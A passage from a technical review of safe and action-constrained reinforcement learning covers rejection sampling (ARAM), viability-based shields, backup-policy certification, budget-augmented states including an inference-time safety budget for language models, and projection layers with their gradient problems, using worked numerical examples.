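Training is also spread across many preference vectors. If λ_r is uniform between 0 and 1, only 10% of the vectors lie within 0.05 of the test value of 0.9. Most environment steps therefore come from policies that the user will never run, and the networks use part of their capacity to represent those policies. ARAM partly makes up for this by reusing transitions across preferences. If all weightings have nearly the same best policy, as the equivalence proposition suggests for non-negative rewards, the networks should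 also need less extra capacity than in problems whose objectives conflict.

### ARAM against fixed weights

Hung and colleagues compared ARAM with single-objective SAC at three fixed preference vectors, (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9). They ran each variant with five random seeds on HalfCheetah and Ant, and plotted each run's forward reward against its valid action rate. ARAM found policies that did well on both measures, but no fixed vector did. Hung and colleagues attribute this to knowledge shared between preferences, and conclude that tuning λ directly can be rather ineffective. The learning curves are titled HalfCheetah and Ant, but their caption names HopperVel, a task in which a hopping robot must hold a speed of 3 metres per second.

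Five seeds are enough to establish a large difference but not a small one. If all five ARAM runs scored higher than all five runs of a fixed-weight variant, chance would produce that ordering in 1 of 252 cases. ARAM's return in HalfCheetah averaged 8,380 with a spread of 1,110. If that spread is a standard deviation and another method's returns varied as much, the two means would have to differ by about 1,600, or 19%, to pass a standard significance test.

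Averages over five runs can also hide a single failure. ARAM's valid action rate in HalfCheetah was 0.78 with a spread of 0.29. Four runs at 0.925 and one at 0.20 would give these figures, but so could five runs scattered more evenly. A user who trains only one policy would want to know which of these happened.

The cause of ARAM's advantage is also unclear. Besides covering many preferences, ARAM uses the stored critics, which an ordinary single-objective SAC lacks. Testing a fixed-weight variant with stored critics would separate the two effects. In the (0.1, 0.9) variant, the task reward also counts for only a ninth as much as it does at (0.9, 0.1). With a fixed α, this variant may have learned poorly because the entropy bonus outweighed the task reward.

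HalfCheetah and Ant are also similar tasks: in both, a legged robot has to run forwards, and ARAM earned large positive returns. The comparison does not include the bicycle tasks, where choosing a preference vector is riskier because rewards are negative.

### The size of the penalty

Hung and colleagues trained ARAM with K = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 on HopperVel and Ant, and both the return and the valid action rate stayed stable. They take this as support for using a single K in all their tasks, but do not say which value they used.

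Some of this stability follows from the method's design. The balance between the two rewards depends on λ_c·K/λ_r, so doubling K at λ = (0.9, 0.1) has the same effect as keeping K fixed and changing λ to (0.82, 0.18), and ARAM already trains on both vectors. The ratio λ_c/λ_r varies by a factor of 81 across the three fixed weightings, while K varied by a factor of only 4.

As in Ant, the penalty in HopperVel was small next to the reward lost to delay. ARAM's return there was 649, or about 0.65 per step if episodes last 1,000 steps. At λ = (0.9, 0.1), the delay from a rejected draw then loses about 0.58 in weighted reward, and the penalty adds between 0.005 and 0.02 to that loss. Raising K from its lowest to its highest value changes the total loss by less than 3%, so even a method sensitive to this total might show no visible change. The bicycle tasks, with their negative rewards, would be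 a harder test.

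## Constraints that reach beyond a single step

The methods described so far take the feasible set C(s) as given and test one action at a time. They assume that C(s) is never empty but do not ensure this, so an action that satisfies every constraint now can lead to a state with no feasible action.

Consider a car approaching a stationary obstacle. Its state is the gap x in metres and the speed v in m/s. Once a second, the controller chooses an acceleration a between −5 (full braking) and 3 m/s² and holds it. Suppose C(s) rules out only collisions within the next second. The car covers v + a/2 metres in that time, so the constraint is v + a/2 ≤ x.

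At 20 m/s with a gap of 39 metres, even full acceleration covers only 21.5 metres in the next second, so the rule allows every action. But the car needs v²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so a collision is already unavoidable. If the car brakes fully, its gap and speed each second are (39, 20), (21.5, 15), (9, 10) and (1.5, 5). C(s) becomes empty only in the last state, three seconds later, because full braking still covers 2.5 metres. The car hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s.

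### Invariant sets

A set of states V is *control-invariant*, or *viable*, if every state in V has at least one action that meets the constraints and keeps the next state in V. If the next state is random, every possible next state must lie in V. For the car, the largest such set contains the states with x ≥ v²/10. A controller that looks ahead uses the smaller feasible set

C_V(s) = {a in C(s) : the next state lies in V}.

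This set is never empty for a state in V, so a controller that starts in V and always chooses from C_V(s) never reaches a dead end. For a car that is still moving after the step, the condition is (v + a)²/10 ≤ x − v − a/2. At 20 m/s it gives:

| Gap (m) | Accelerations allowed with look-ahead (m/s²) | Acceptance probability, uniform draws |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | −5 to 3 | 1 |
| 60 | −5 to 0 | 0.63 |
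| 50 | −5 to −2.34 | 0.33 |
| 45 | −5 to −3.63 | 0.17 |
| 40 | −5 only | 0 |
| 39 | none | 0 |

The one-step rule allows all accelerations in every row. At 40 metres, the look-ahead set contains only one action, which a continuous policy draws with probability zero. A sampler can therefore fail even inside V, so it needs full braking as a fallback.

### Pruning dead ends on a grid

Few systems have a formula as simple as x ≥ v²/10, so a program usually has to find V numerically. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) does this for a simulated hypersonic aircraft. The state consists of altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass. The controller's 20 actions combine five angles of attack with four throttle settings. Hard limits cap aerodynamic pressure, airframe load and heating, and keep the speed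 between Mach 4 and Mach 15.

The method divides the state space into about 10,000 bins and picks one representative state for each. It then prunes the bins:

1. Simulate each of the 20 actions for one step from the representative state of every remaining bin.
2. Delete a bin if no action both meets the hard limits and ends in a remaining bin.
3. Repeat until a pass deletes nothing.

If each of the doomed car's four states were a bin, the first pass would delete (1.5, 5), where every action causes a collision. The second would delete (9, 10), because even its best action leads to the deleted bin. The next two passes would delete (21.5, 15) and then (39, 20).

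During learning, the controller chooses only actions that meet the limits and lead to a surviving bin. The value updates take their maximum over the same actions, so a forbidden action with a high estimated value can't distort them.

The guarantee applies to the bins, and it carries over to the aircraft only if every state in a bin behaves like its representative. Suppose a bin for the car covers gaps of 40 to 50 metres and speeds of 18 to 22 m/s. The bin's centre, a 45-metre gap at 20 m/s, is viable, but a car with a 41-metre gap at 22 m/s needs 48.4 metres to stop. A strict guarantee would have to cover the worst state in each bin. The method also checks the limits only at the end of each step, so it would miss a violation that starts and ends within a step.

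Rastgoftar reports one simulated flight, in which the aircraft started with a flight-path angle outside the desired range and returned to its cruising condition without breaking a hard limit. A single flight is weak evidence. The training procedure also resets any episode that breaks a hard limit, which would be unnecessary if the guarantee carried over exactly. The grid is also hard to extend to more variables. With ten bins per variable, it grows from 10,000 cells for four variables to ten billion for ten.

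### Certifying states with a backup policy

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) introduces PS2-RL, which avoids the grid by simulating a fixed *backup policy* from the current state. The state passes if the simulated path stays within the safety limits for a horizon T and ends in a small *base set*, where a simple controller can provably keep the system forever. For the car, the backup policy could be full braking, and the base set could be the states where the car has stopped short of the obstacle. The horizon would need to be at least 4 seconds to certify a speed of 20 m/s.

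The states that pass form a control-invariant set, because the backup policy always supplies a next action. A poor backup makes this set smaller but not unsafe. If the backup brakes at only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so at that speed the test rejects gaps between 40 and 80 metres that full braking would have certified.

Yun and colleagues therefore train the backup policy by reinforcement learning. The policy earns a reward of βᴺ, where β is a discount factor, if it reaches the base set in N steps without leaving the safe region, and zero otherwise, so faster recovery earns more. They have to certify only the base set and its controller, because they can check by simulation whether the learned policy succeeds from a given state.

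In a second phase, they fix the backup policy and train a task policy through a *control-invariant layer*. This layer replaces the task policy's output with the nearest action that satisfies a set of constraints along the simulated backup path. At each point on the path, the constraint limits how fast the safety margin may shrink:

rate of change of the margin + α(margin) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(h) = h, a margin of 2 metres may shrink by at most 2 metres per second, and a margin of zero may not shrink at all. These inequalities are linear in the action, so the allowed set is convex and a quadratic program can find the nearest point.

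The experiments used two tracking tasks with reference paths designed to leave the safe region. In one, a vehicle had to follow a curve that swings 2.5 metres to either side while staying within 1.8 metres of the lane's centre. In the other, a quadrotor with ten state variables had to fly a vertical loop that peaks at 3.5 metres while staying under a 3-metre ceiling. Each method had ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run.

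| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: lateral error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| SAC, low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| SAC, high penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| SAC, limit on expected cost | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |

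The learned backup nearly halved the lateral error in the lane task and more than halved the quadrotor's position error. In a separate lane test with a longer horizon, its invariant set covered 98% of the largest possible one on the cross-section that Yun and colleagues examined.

SAC with a high penalty also kept every lane episode safe, but its safety depended on what it had learned, whereas PS2-RL relies on the layer. When Yun and colleagues removed the layer from a trained quadrotor policy, no episode was safe.

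Even 10,000 safe episodes can only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. The theorem gives a stronger guarantee, but it requires the designer to know the equations of motion, which must be deterministic and linear in the action. The system must start inside the invariant set, and the controller must act often enough for its checks to cover the time between them. The layer also tests the backup path only at a finite number of points.

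The computation grows much more slowly with the number of state variables than a grid does. Its main part, tracing how an action affects the backup path, grows with the cube of that number. Adding two side walls to the quadrotor task raised the number of inequalities from 110 to 312 but increased the time per decision by only about a third, to 0.82 milliseconds.

### When the feasible set is wrong

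A feasible set that looks ahead depends on a forecast, so an error can lead to a collision several steps later. In each of the following cases, the sampler works correctly and the executed action lies in the calculated set, but the set itself is wrong:

- *Model error.* On a wet road, the car brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 5, so it needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. At a gap of 45 metres, the check still finds allowed actions, although none can prevent the collision.
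- *Sensing error.* The sensor reports 20 m/s when the true speed is 21. The car then needs 44.1 metres instead of 40.
- *Delay.* The measured gap is 0.2 seconds old. At 20 m/s, the true gap is 4 metres shorter.

A designer can guard against such errors by planning for the worst case. Suppose the brakes always achieve at least 4 m/s², the speed reading is wrong by at most 1 m/s and the gap reading by at most 2 metres. At a measured speed of 20 m/s, the controller should require a measured gap of 21²/8 + 2 = 57.1 metres. The larger margin shrinks the feasible set and lowers the acceptance probability. It protects the car only while the assumed bounds hold. Neither the flight shield nor PS2-RL includes such a margin, and both papers leave uncertain dynamics to future work.

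A disturbance can also push the system out of V, for example when another vehicle cuts in front of the car. There is then no feasible action, so redrawing never finishes and projection has no solution. No enforcement method can restore the guarantee from such a state, so the designer has to choose the least harmful action, such as full braking.

The calculated set can also be empty when the true state is still viable. If the gap sensor can be wrong by 2 metres, for example, a new reading may place the car closer to the obstacle than it really is. The controller can prepare for this by storing the braking plan from its last successful check. If the model was right and that check allowed for sensing errors, the stored plan remains safe even if the new reading makes the calculated set empty.

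### Limits on how fast an action may change

A rate limit restricts how much each component of the action can change from one step to the next, |aₜ − aₜ₋₁| ≤ δ. Robots need such limits because a motor's inertia and power supply restrict how far a joint command can move in one control step. A larger change may trigger overcurrent protection or damage the joint. *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* gives the example of the Unitree H1, a humanoid robot whose hip commands may change 2.2 times as fast as its ankle commands.

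The same paper claims that acceptance-rejection sampling, as in ARAM, requires relatively stable feasible sets during training and "cannot directly accommodate" sets that shift with the previous action. This doesn't follow from the definition of C(s), which may depend on the state. If the state includes the previous action, the rate limit becomes

C(s, aₜ₋₁) = {a : |aⁱ − aⁱₜ₋₁| ≤ δⁱ for every component i},

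together with the usual limits on each component. ARAM already handles the power limit in HalfCheetah, which also changes from step to step. The paper itself adds the previous action to the state for its own method, and proves that the result is a valid Markov decision process. To use this state in the AUTO-MDP, a designer only has to ensure that a rejected draw leaves the stored action unchanged, because the motors never received it.

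The objection is stronger as a point about efficiency. Suppose a robot has six torques between −1 and 1 and a rate limit of δ = 0.1. When no torque is near its limits, each can take values in an interval of length 0.2, a tenth of its full range. A uniform draw is therefore feasible with probability 0.1⁶, or one in a million. At that rate, ARAM would record about a million rejected draws for each executed action. If every torque is at one of its limits, each interval is half as long and the probability falls to one in 64 million.

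A better proposal policy avoids most of this extra sampling. If the network outputs the change in the action instead of the action itself, its draws can centre on the previous action. Away from the edges, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 per torque gives an acceptance probability of 0.10, and a standard deviation of 0.05 gives 0.76. When the rate and size limits are the only constraints, the feasible set is a box, so the sampler can draw each component from its truncated distribution without rejecting anything. The paper's experiments do not include ARAM, so they do not show how well it would perform.

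A rate limit alone never creates a dead end, because repeating the previous action is always allowed, but it can create one when combined with another constraint. Suppose the car's acceleration can change by at most 2 m/s² from one second to the next, and the car is travelling at 20 m/s after a second of accelerating at 3 m/s². If it brakes as quickly as the limit allows, its acceleration is 1, −1 and −3 m/s² over the next three seconds before it reaches −5. The car covers 59.5 metres in those three seconds and another 28.9 metres under full braking. It needs a gap of 88.4 metres, compared with 40 metres without the rate limit, so its invariant set must depend on the previous action.

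### Limits on a running total

Some constraints apply to a total over many steps, such as the energy a robot draws from its battery. A constrained MDP limits only the average total, so single episodes can exceed the limit. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, aim to keep every episode within the limit by adding the remaining budget z to the state. The budget starts at z₀ = d, and after each step

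zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − l(sₜ, aₜ)) / γ_l,

where l is the cost of the step, which is never negative, and γ_l is the discount factor for costs. The division adjusts for the lower weight of later costs, since the same remainder can cover more of them. With d = 10 and γ_l = 0.99, a step that costs 1 leaves a budget of 9/0.99 = 9.09, whereas a free step raises the budget from 10 to 10.1. The budget covers ten consecutive steps that cost 1 each, but not an eleventh.

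The method then changes the objective. Sootla and colleagues minimise a task cost (the negative of reward), which is unchanged while z is at least zero and becomes infinite once z is negative. Because the costs that use up the budget are never negative, z stays negative once the budget is overspent.

The change turns the constrained problem into an ordinary decision process with a larger state, which standard algorithms such as PPO and SAC can solve. The policy can take more risks while the budget is large and become cautious as the budget shrinks. If training episodes start with different budgets, a single policy can learn to handle them all.

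In this setting, *almost surely* means that an episode exceeds the limit with probability zero. If a policy had any chance of overspending, its expected cost would be infinite, so a policy with a finite expected cost overspends with probability zero. The argument requires that such a policy exists and that the penalty is actually infinite.

A computer has to use a large finite penalty n instead. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values approach those of the infinite penalty as n grows, but for a fixed n, the best policy may still carry a small risk of exhausting the budget. Suppose a shortcut reduces the task cost by 5 but has a 0.1% chance of exhausting the budget at step 100. With a task discount factor of 0.99, the penalties from that step onwards total 36.6n after discounting, so the expected penalty is 0.0366n. The shortcut is worthwhile for any n below about 137. The method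 also doesn't block actions during training, so the learner can exceed the budget while it explores.

A designer who can calculate the cost of an action in advance can enforce the budget as a per-step limit, with the feasible set

C(s, z) = {a : l(s, a) ≤ z}.

The controller then never exceeds its budget, even during training, but it can still reach a dead end. A robot with 7 units of charge left may be 8 units away from its charger and still have actions that use 7 units or less. To prevent this, z must always be at least the smallest amount needed to reach a state where the robot can continue without using more charge, so a budget needs an invariant set too.

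### A safety budget for generated text

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of budget to language models. The state consists of the prompt, the text so far and the remaining budget, and each action adds one token. A learned cost model rates how harmful the text is, and its scores reduce the budget. A separate reward model rates how helpful the finished answer is.

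Their method, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model's weights unchanged and searches among its possible outputs:

1. Sample several continuations of a fixed length.
2. Give a large penalty to any finished answer that has exhausted the budget and to any unfinished one that a critic expects to exhaust it. Score the others by their actual or predicted helpfulness.
3. Keep the best few and continue from them until the answers are complete.

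The critic is a small network that takes the language model's internal state and the remaining budget as input. It learns from five sampled answers to each training prompt to predict whether the budget will last and how helpful the finished answer will be. The budget prediction is a learned test of viability, because it can rule out a text that is still within budget but likely to exceed it. Ji and colleagues also considered adding the budget to methods that select one token at a time, but found this ineffective because the budget has no influence in those methods until it runs out, when it is too late to recover.

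If none of the continuations seems safe, InferenceGuard samples again and avoids tokens that appeared at the same position in failed attempts. After a fixed number of rounds, it continues with the candidates it has, safe or not. It lacks a feasible fallback, which a standard refusal with a known low cost could provide.

Ji and colleagues tested the method on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for evaluating language model safety, with a budget of 10. With Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, 91.04% of answers stayed within the budget. With the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3, all answers did. These were the highest rates among the methods compared.

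By the theorem, an optimal policy with a finite expected cost stays within the budget with probability one. This guarantee doesn't extend to a search over a limited number of samples, as shown by the 9% of Alpaca answers that exceeded the budget. The paper's introduction describes "almost surely" as a probability approaching one, which is weaker than the standard meaning used in its proof.

Both the method and its evaluation depend on the cost model. An answer counts as safe if its total score is at most 10, so a harmful answer that the cost model scores too low can pass both the search and the evaluation. The 100% for Beaver therefore reflects the cost model's scores, and people might judge some of those answers harmful.

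The theory also assumes that scores are never negative. If the cost model gave harmless text a negative score, a polite opening could increase the budget left for a harmful passage later. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety measures) to future work. These could be especially damaging if they lead to harmful answers that the cost model fails to detect.

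## Projecting actions onto the allowed set

A controller that uses projection needs only one draw. It takes an action z from the policy and executes the nearest feasible action:

Proj(z) = the a in C(s) that minimises ‖a − z‖,

where ‖a − z‖ is the straight-line distance between the two. A feasible action is its own nearest point, so projection leaves it unchanged.

### Computing the nearest feasible action

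Some feasible sets have a formula. For a box, the program clips each component to its limits. For Reacher's disc, it shrinks the torque pair to length 0.224, so (0.3, 0.4) becomes (0.13, 0.18). For a single linear limit w·a ≤ b, it subtracts a multiple of w:

Proj(z) = z − max(0, w·z − b)·w / ‖w‖².

Projecting onto several linear limits at once usually requires solving a quadratic program (QP). Suppose the policy for the three-station bicycle task proposes (50, 30, 25), but the numbers must sum to exactly 90 and none may exceed 35. Subtracting 5 from each gives the right sum but leaves 45 bicycles at the first station. Clipping that station to 35 then leaves only 80 in total. The QP applies all the limits together, including the exact sum that rejection could not enforce, and returns (35, 30, 25).

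HalfCheetah's power limit is also linear in this sense, because it is equivalent to 64 linear inequalities, one for each combination of signs. Kasaura and colleagues note that curved convex limits require a more general convex program. Papers often call any of these computations a QP, even when a formula is enough.

Projected actions lie on the boundary of the allowed set, so a small solver error can put them outside it. Projecting onto a slightly smaller set leaves room for this error. The solver can also fail when an action is very far from the set, so Kasaura and colleagues squashed the network's outputs into the box before projecting them.

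Non-convex sets are harder to project onto because the nearest point may not be unique. Suppose the vehicle passing the post must steer between 5 and 20 degrees to either side. Projection turns a raw angle of 0.1 degrees left into 5 degrees left, and 0.1 degrees right into 5 degrees right. A raw angle of zero is equally close to both. If the set is a union of a few convex pieces, a program can project onto each piece and keep the closest result. In general, a numerical search may stop at a point that is only locally nearest, or fail to find a feasible point.

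### One policy under projection and rejection

Suppose a policy draws actions from a Gaussian with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and only actions a ≤ 1 are feasible. The limit is one standard deviation below the mean, so 16% of draws are feasible. Projection moves the other 84% to exactly 1, whereas rejection discards them. The last three rows of the table give the average squared distance between the executed action and the best action, for three possible values of the best action.

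| | Projection | Rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Draws per executed action | 1 | 6.3 on average |
| Share of actions exactly at 1 | 84% | 0% |
| Mean executed action | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Squared distance, best action at 1 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Squared distance, best action at 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Squared distance, best action at 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Projection suits tasks whose best action lies on the boundary of the allowed set, such as running as fast as a power limit permits, while rejection suits tasks whose best action lies inside the set. Rejection also gives the learner more varied experience, because most projected actions are identical.

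Training can reduce both disadvantages. If the policy's mean moves to 1 and its standard deviation shrinks to 0.05, rejection gives an average action of 0.96 and takes two draws on average. A projected policy can reach an interior optimum if its mean moves inside the set, but this requires a learning signal that moves the mean in that direction.

### Projection layers and the zero-gradient problem

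Two methods from 2018 brought projection into deep reinforcement learning. OptLayer, by Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, placed a differentiable quadratic program after the policy network to enforce linear limits on robots. The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues approximated the safety constraints with linear ones and projected actions onto the set those allow, so its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the approximation.

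To train through such a layer, the program needs the projection's *Jacobian*, the matrix that gives the change in each component of the output for a small change in each component of the input. For the unit disc, Proj(z) = z/‖z‖ whenever z lies outside. At z = (2, 0), the Jacobian is

diag(0, 0.5).

Changing the first component from 2 to 2.1 has no effect, because the executed action is still (1, 0). Changing the second component from 0 to 0.1 raises the executed second component by about 0.05. If the critic's slope at (1, 0) is (−3, 1), the actor therefore receives (0, 0.5), without the strong signal to reduce the first component.

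This is the *zero-gradient problem*. It is harmless if (1, 0) is the best feasible action, since (2, 0) already produces it. If the best action is (0.3, 0), the raw action has to move inwards, but the gradient in this state has no component in that direction. Only updates for other states can move it inwards, because they change the same network weights.

The signal along the boundary also weakens as the raw action moves farther from the feasible set. At (10, 0), the second entry of the Jacobian is 0.1. At a corner, the whole Jacobian can be zero. If the feasible set is a square with corners at (±1, ±1), a raw action of (2, 3) projects to (1, 1), and a small change in either component leaves the projection unchanged.

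A QP solver has no simple formula to differentiate, so the program differentiates the equations that hold at its solution. With one active limit w·a = b, the solution satisfies a = z − νw for some number ν. For a small change dz in the raw action, the two equations give

da = dz − w(w·dz)/‖w‖².

When the proposed action changes, the executed action changes with it, except along w, the direction perpendicular to the limit. Each additional independent active limit removes another direction in which the executed action can change.

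Lin and colleagues identified the zero-gradient problem in action-constrained learning in 2021. They point out that projecting a single number onto the non-negative range gives the rectified linear unit, a common neural network component whose gradient is zero for every negative input. They expect the problem to be worst early in training, when the raw actions may lie far from the feasible set.

They also measured this by combining OptLayer with *deep deterministic policy gradient* (DDPG), an algorithm whose actor outputs a single action and is updated using the critic's gradient, and training it on the five-station bicycle task. The gradient was always non-zero on the output side of the layer but mostly close to zero on the input side, and the policy hardly improved.

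### Projection in the environment or in the policy

A designer does not have to differentiate the projection. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compared two ways to train with it:

- *Projection in the environment.* The learner treats the projection as part of the environment's response. The critic estimates the value of the raw action, and the learning algorithm stays the same.
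- *Projection in the policy.* The projection is the policy's last layer. The critic estimates the value of the executed action, and a deterministic actor's gradient passes through the Jacobian.

Both formulations provably have the same optimal value in every state. In each, the policy produces a raw action, the projection turns it into a feasible one, and the environment responds, so a raw policy earns the same return in both. Any feasible policy can also serve as a raw policy, because projection leaves its actions unchanged.

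The theorem assumes that the feasible set is non-empty in every state considered and lies within the range of raw actions. Markgraf and colleagues also assume that the set is convex, so that each raw action has exactly one projection. The argument needs only a fixed rule for ties, so it would also cover the vehicle that can pass the post on either side. A more restrictive assumption is that the learner can choose any policy. Markgraf and colleagues acknowledge that the result offers limited practical guidance, because learners rarely find optimal policies in continuous problems.

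The theorem does rule out one explanation for poor results. Every feasible allocation is its own projection, so the best one is always reachable. Hung and colleagues attribute the weak performance of projection methods in resource allocation to optimal solutions that projection cannot find directly, but the difficulty must lie in how the policy learns to propose the best allocation.

### Gradients for stochastic policies

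Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two formulations are identical in practice for some stochastic algorithms, such as *advantage actor-critic* (A2C), which calculates advantages from rewards and a critic that depends only on the state. With the same starting parameters and settings, both versions make the same updates.

Both use the score of the raw action, ∇log π(z|s). Unlike the score under rejection, it needs no correction, because projection applies a fixed function after an ordinary draw. The program must still store the raw action. In the Gaussian example, suppose the policy draws 1.8 and the controller executes 1. The score with respect to the mean is (1.8 − 1.5)/0.25 = +1.2. Computing it from the executed action would give −2, which has the wrong sign.

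Aliasing, the mapping of many infeasible actions to one feasible action, still weakens this gradient. Draws of 1.2 and 1.8 lead to the same reward and next state, which gives the learner no basis for preferring either. Suppose the return rises linearly with the executed action. Raising the policy's mean by a small amount then raises the average executed action by only 0.16 times that amount, because the executed action changes only for the 16% of draws below 1. If the mean is 3, four standard deviations above the limit, the factor drops to 0.00003.

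The exact gradient for rejection is 0.20 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, so it remains useful much further from the feasible set. However, the sampler needs almost 32,000 draws per action to obtain it in the second case.

### Gradients for deterministic policies

With a deterministic policy, where aliasing appears depends on where the projection is. If the projection is in the policy, its Jacobian removes the gradient component perpendicular to the boundary. If it is in the environment, all raw actions with the same projection have the same value, so an exact critic is flat across them. Markgraf and colleagues call this a *flat-lining critic*.

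If the critics are exact, these two effects are the same. A raw action has the same value as its projection, so the chain rule gives both actors the same gradient, which is (0, 0.5) in the unit-disc example.

The difference comes from errors in the learned critic. When the projection is part of the policy, its Jacobian removes the perpendicular signal however accurate the critic is. When the projection is part of the environment, a neural critic that smooths the flat region may leave a slope back towards the feasible set. Markgraf and colleagues expect this formulation to be less affected for that reason, but the critic's error can also create a slope away from the set.

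They illustrated the problem with a simulated quadrotor. For one fixed state, they fitted a critic and then updated a deterministic action 50 times. Neither formulation reached the best feasible action. With the projection in the environment, the raw action stayed outside the feasible set, and projecting it did not give the best feasible action either.

### Penalties that restore the signal

A common remedy when the projection is in the environment is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

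h = w‖z − Proj(z)‖²,

where w sets its weight. At (2, 0) in the unit-disc example, the penalty is w and its slope with respect to the first component is 2w. The critic learns this slope, and the actor moves inwards.

Markgraf and colleagues describe the penalty as changing the optimisation goal, which is true only in that it changes the value of policies that propose infeasible actions. The best achievable value stays the same, because an optimal feasible policy never incurs the penalty and no other policy can gain from it. Unlike ARAM's self-loops, the penalty also works with negative rewards. A projected action still moves the environment forward, so a policy cannot avoid the task by proposing infeasible actions forever.

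A learner can still end up with a worse policy. If a Gaussian policy has a fixed spread and the best action lies on the boundary of the allowed set, some sampled actions will fall outside the set and incur the penalty. Moving the mean further inside, away from the best action, then improves the penalized return.

When the projection is in the policy, a penalty on the reward cannot fix the projection's Jacobian. Earlier methods instead add a term to the actor's loss. One such term is the same squared distance between the raw and projected actions, which Markgraf and colleagues call a *per-sample loss*. OptLayer updated the policy twice, first with the raw action and a penalty, then with the safe action.

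The per-sample loss moves raw actions towards the boundary but not across it. Suppose each update removes 10% of the distance to the unit disc. After 50 updates, a raw action that started at (2, 0) is at about (1.005, 0). The executed action is still (1, 0), and the Jacobian still blocks any gradient towards (0.3, 0). In practice, noise or updates for other states may carry the raw action across the boundary, after which the ordinary gradient applies.

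Markgraf and colleagues propose a *penalty critic*, a second critic that estimates the discounted sum of present and future penalties for a raw action. The actor follows the task critic's slope through the projection, minus the penalty critic's slope at the raw action. The penalty critic's slope doesn't pass through the projection's Jacobian, and it also accounts for actions that lead to states where the controller will need further corrections. In their single-state example, the penalty critic moved the policy into the interior of the feasible set, whereas the per-sample loss had left it at the boundary.

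### How the two formulations compared

Markgraf and colleagues tested the methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, guiding a point robot between obstacles (Seeker), and controlling a building's battery and heat pump. For the deterministic policy they used *twin delayed DDPG* (TD3), a version of DDPG that trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates. They trained each variant seven times and tested each run on ten random seeds.

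The table gives average returns for TD3, where values closer to zero are better. For the methods with penalties, it shows the best result among four values of w.

| Method | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Seeker | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection in the environment | −11.5 | −49.4 | −34.2 | −16.1 |
| Same, with reward penalty | −13.2 | −42.8 | −32.7 | −18.7 |
| Projection in the policy | −10.5 | −66.3 | −51.3 | −26.5 |
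| Same, with per-sample loss | −8.1 | −49.3 | −26.1 | −13.6 |
| Same, with penalty critic | −7.5 | −44.3 | −31.0 | −12.6 |

Placing the projection in the policy without a remedy gave clearly lower returns in three of the four tasks, and several training runs failed to converge. In the quadrotor task, the projection changed almost all of the roughly 200 actions per episode. Both remedies improved the average return in every task.

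These results are consistent with the idea that the better remedy depends on where the best action lies in the allowed set. In Seeker, an obstacle always stands between the robot and its goal, so the best feasible action is usually on the set's boundary, and the per-sample loss did best. The penalty critic did better in the two balancing tasks, where the best action is often inside the set. The pendulum results support this explanation only weakly, because the two remedies' returns differed by only 0.6, with a standard deviation of about 6.

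The comparison favours the remedies in one respect, since each remedy had four chances to find a good weight and the basic methods had only one. Markgraf and colleagues report that, in every task, at least one remedy for projection in the policy matched or outperformed the reward penalty in the environment. Requiring only one remedy to do this is a lenient standard, because a designer has to choose a remedy before knowing which will do better.

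The reward penalty could also lower the return considerably. In the pendulum task, the basic method with the projection in the environment almost never needed a correction after training, yet adding a penalty with w = 2 lowered its return from −11.5 to −45.5. In the building task, a penalty with w = 1 removed all corrections but lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1, so a policy that rarely needs projection is not always better.

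For A2C, the two basic formulations gave identical results, as the proof implies. The reward penalty raised the return from −66.1 to −50.3 in the quadrotor task but lowered it in Seeker at every weight, from −19.5 to as low as −56.1. The A2C figures for the per-sample loss in the building task are unusable because they all match the TD3 figures, including the standard deviations. This is probably a copying error.

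Placing the projection in the policy also made training 3.6 to 12.3 times slower, mainly because of the derivative calculations. The slowdown was smallest in Seeker, where the solver only had to keep a point inside a set, while in the other tasks it had to keep a set of possible next states inside a safe set. These times were measured with a general-purpose optimisation library, and Markgraf and colleagues expect newer solvers to reduce the slowdown.

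### Training the critic on raw actions

Placing the projection in the environment only works if the critic learns the values of raw actions. An older baseline, which Kasaura and colleagues call DPro, mixes the two formulations by training the critic on executed actions but updating the actor with the critic's slope at the raw action. In the unit-disc example, the critic is trained only on actions inside the disc, so the slope the actor uses at (2, 0) is an extrapolation and may point in any direction.

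Kasaura and colleagues correct this in DPre, a version of TD3 that trains both networks on raw actions. DPre+ adds a penalty for constraint violations. SPre and SPre+ do the same with soft actor-critic (SAC). For linear limits Aa ≤ b, the penalty is

‖max(Az − b, 0)‖,

with each row of A scaled to length one, so that each positive entry measures how far the action lies beyond one limit.

This penalty is not squared, so its gradient does not shrink near the boundary. For a single linear constraint, the gradient has norm one everywhere outside the allowed set. A gradient update with a fixed step size can therefore carry the raw action across the boundary, whereas updates from a squared penalty shrink as the action approaches it.

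Correcting the critic's inputs raised the average return in Reacher with the disc limit from −4.7 for DPro to 17.8 for DPre. Lin and colleagues had used DPro as their main projection baseline, so part of the advantage they found for their own method may come from comparing it with a weak baseline.

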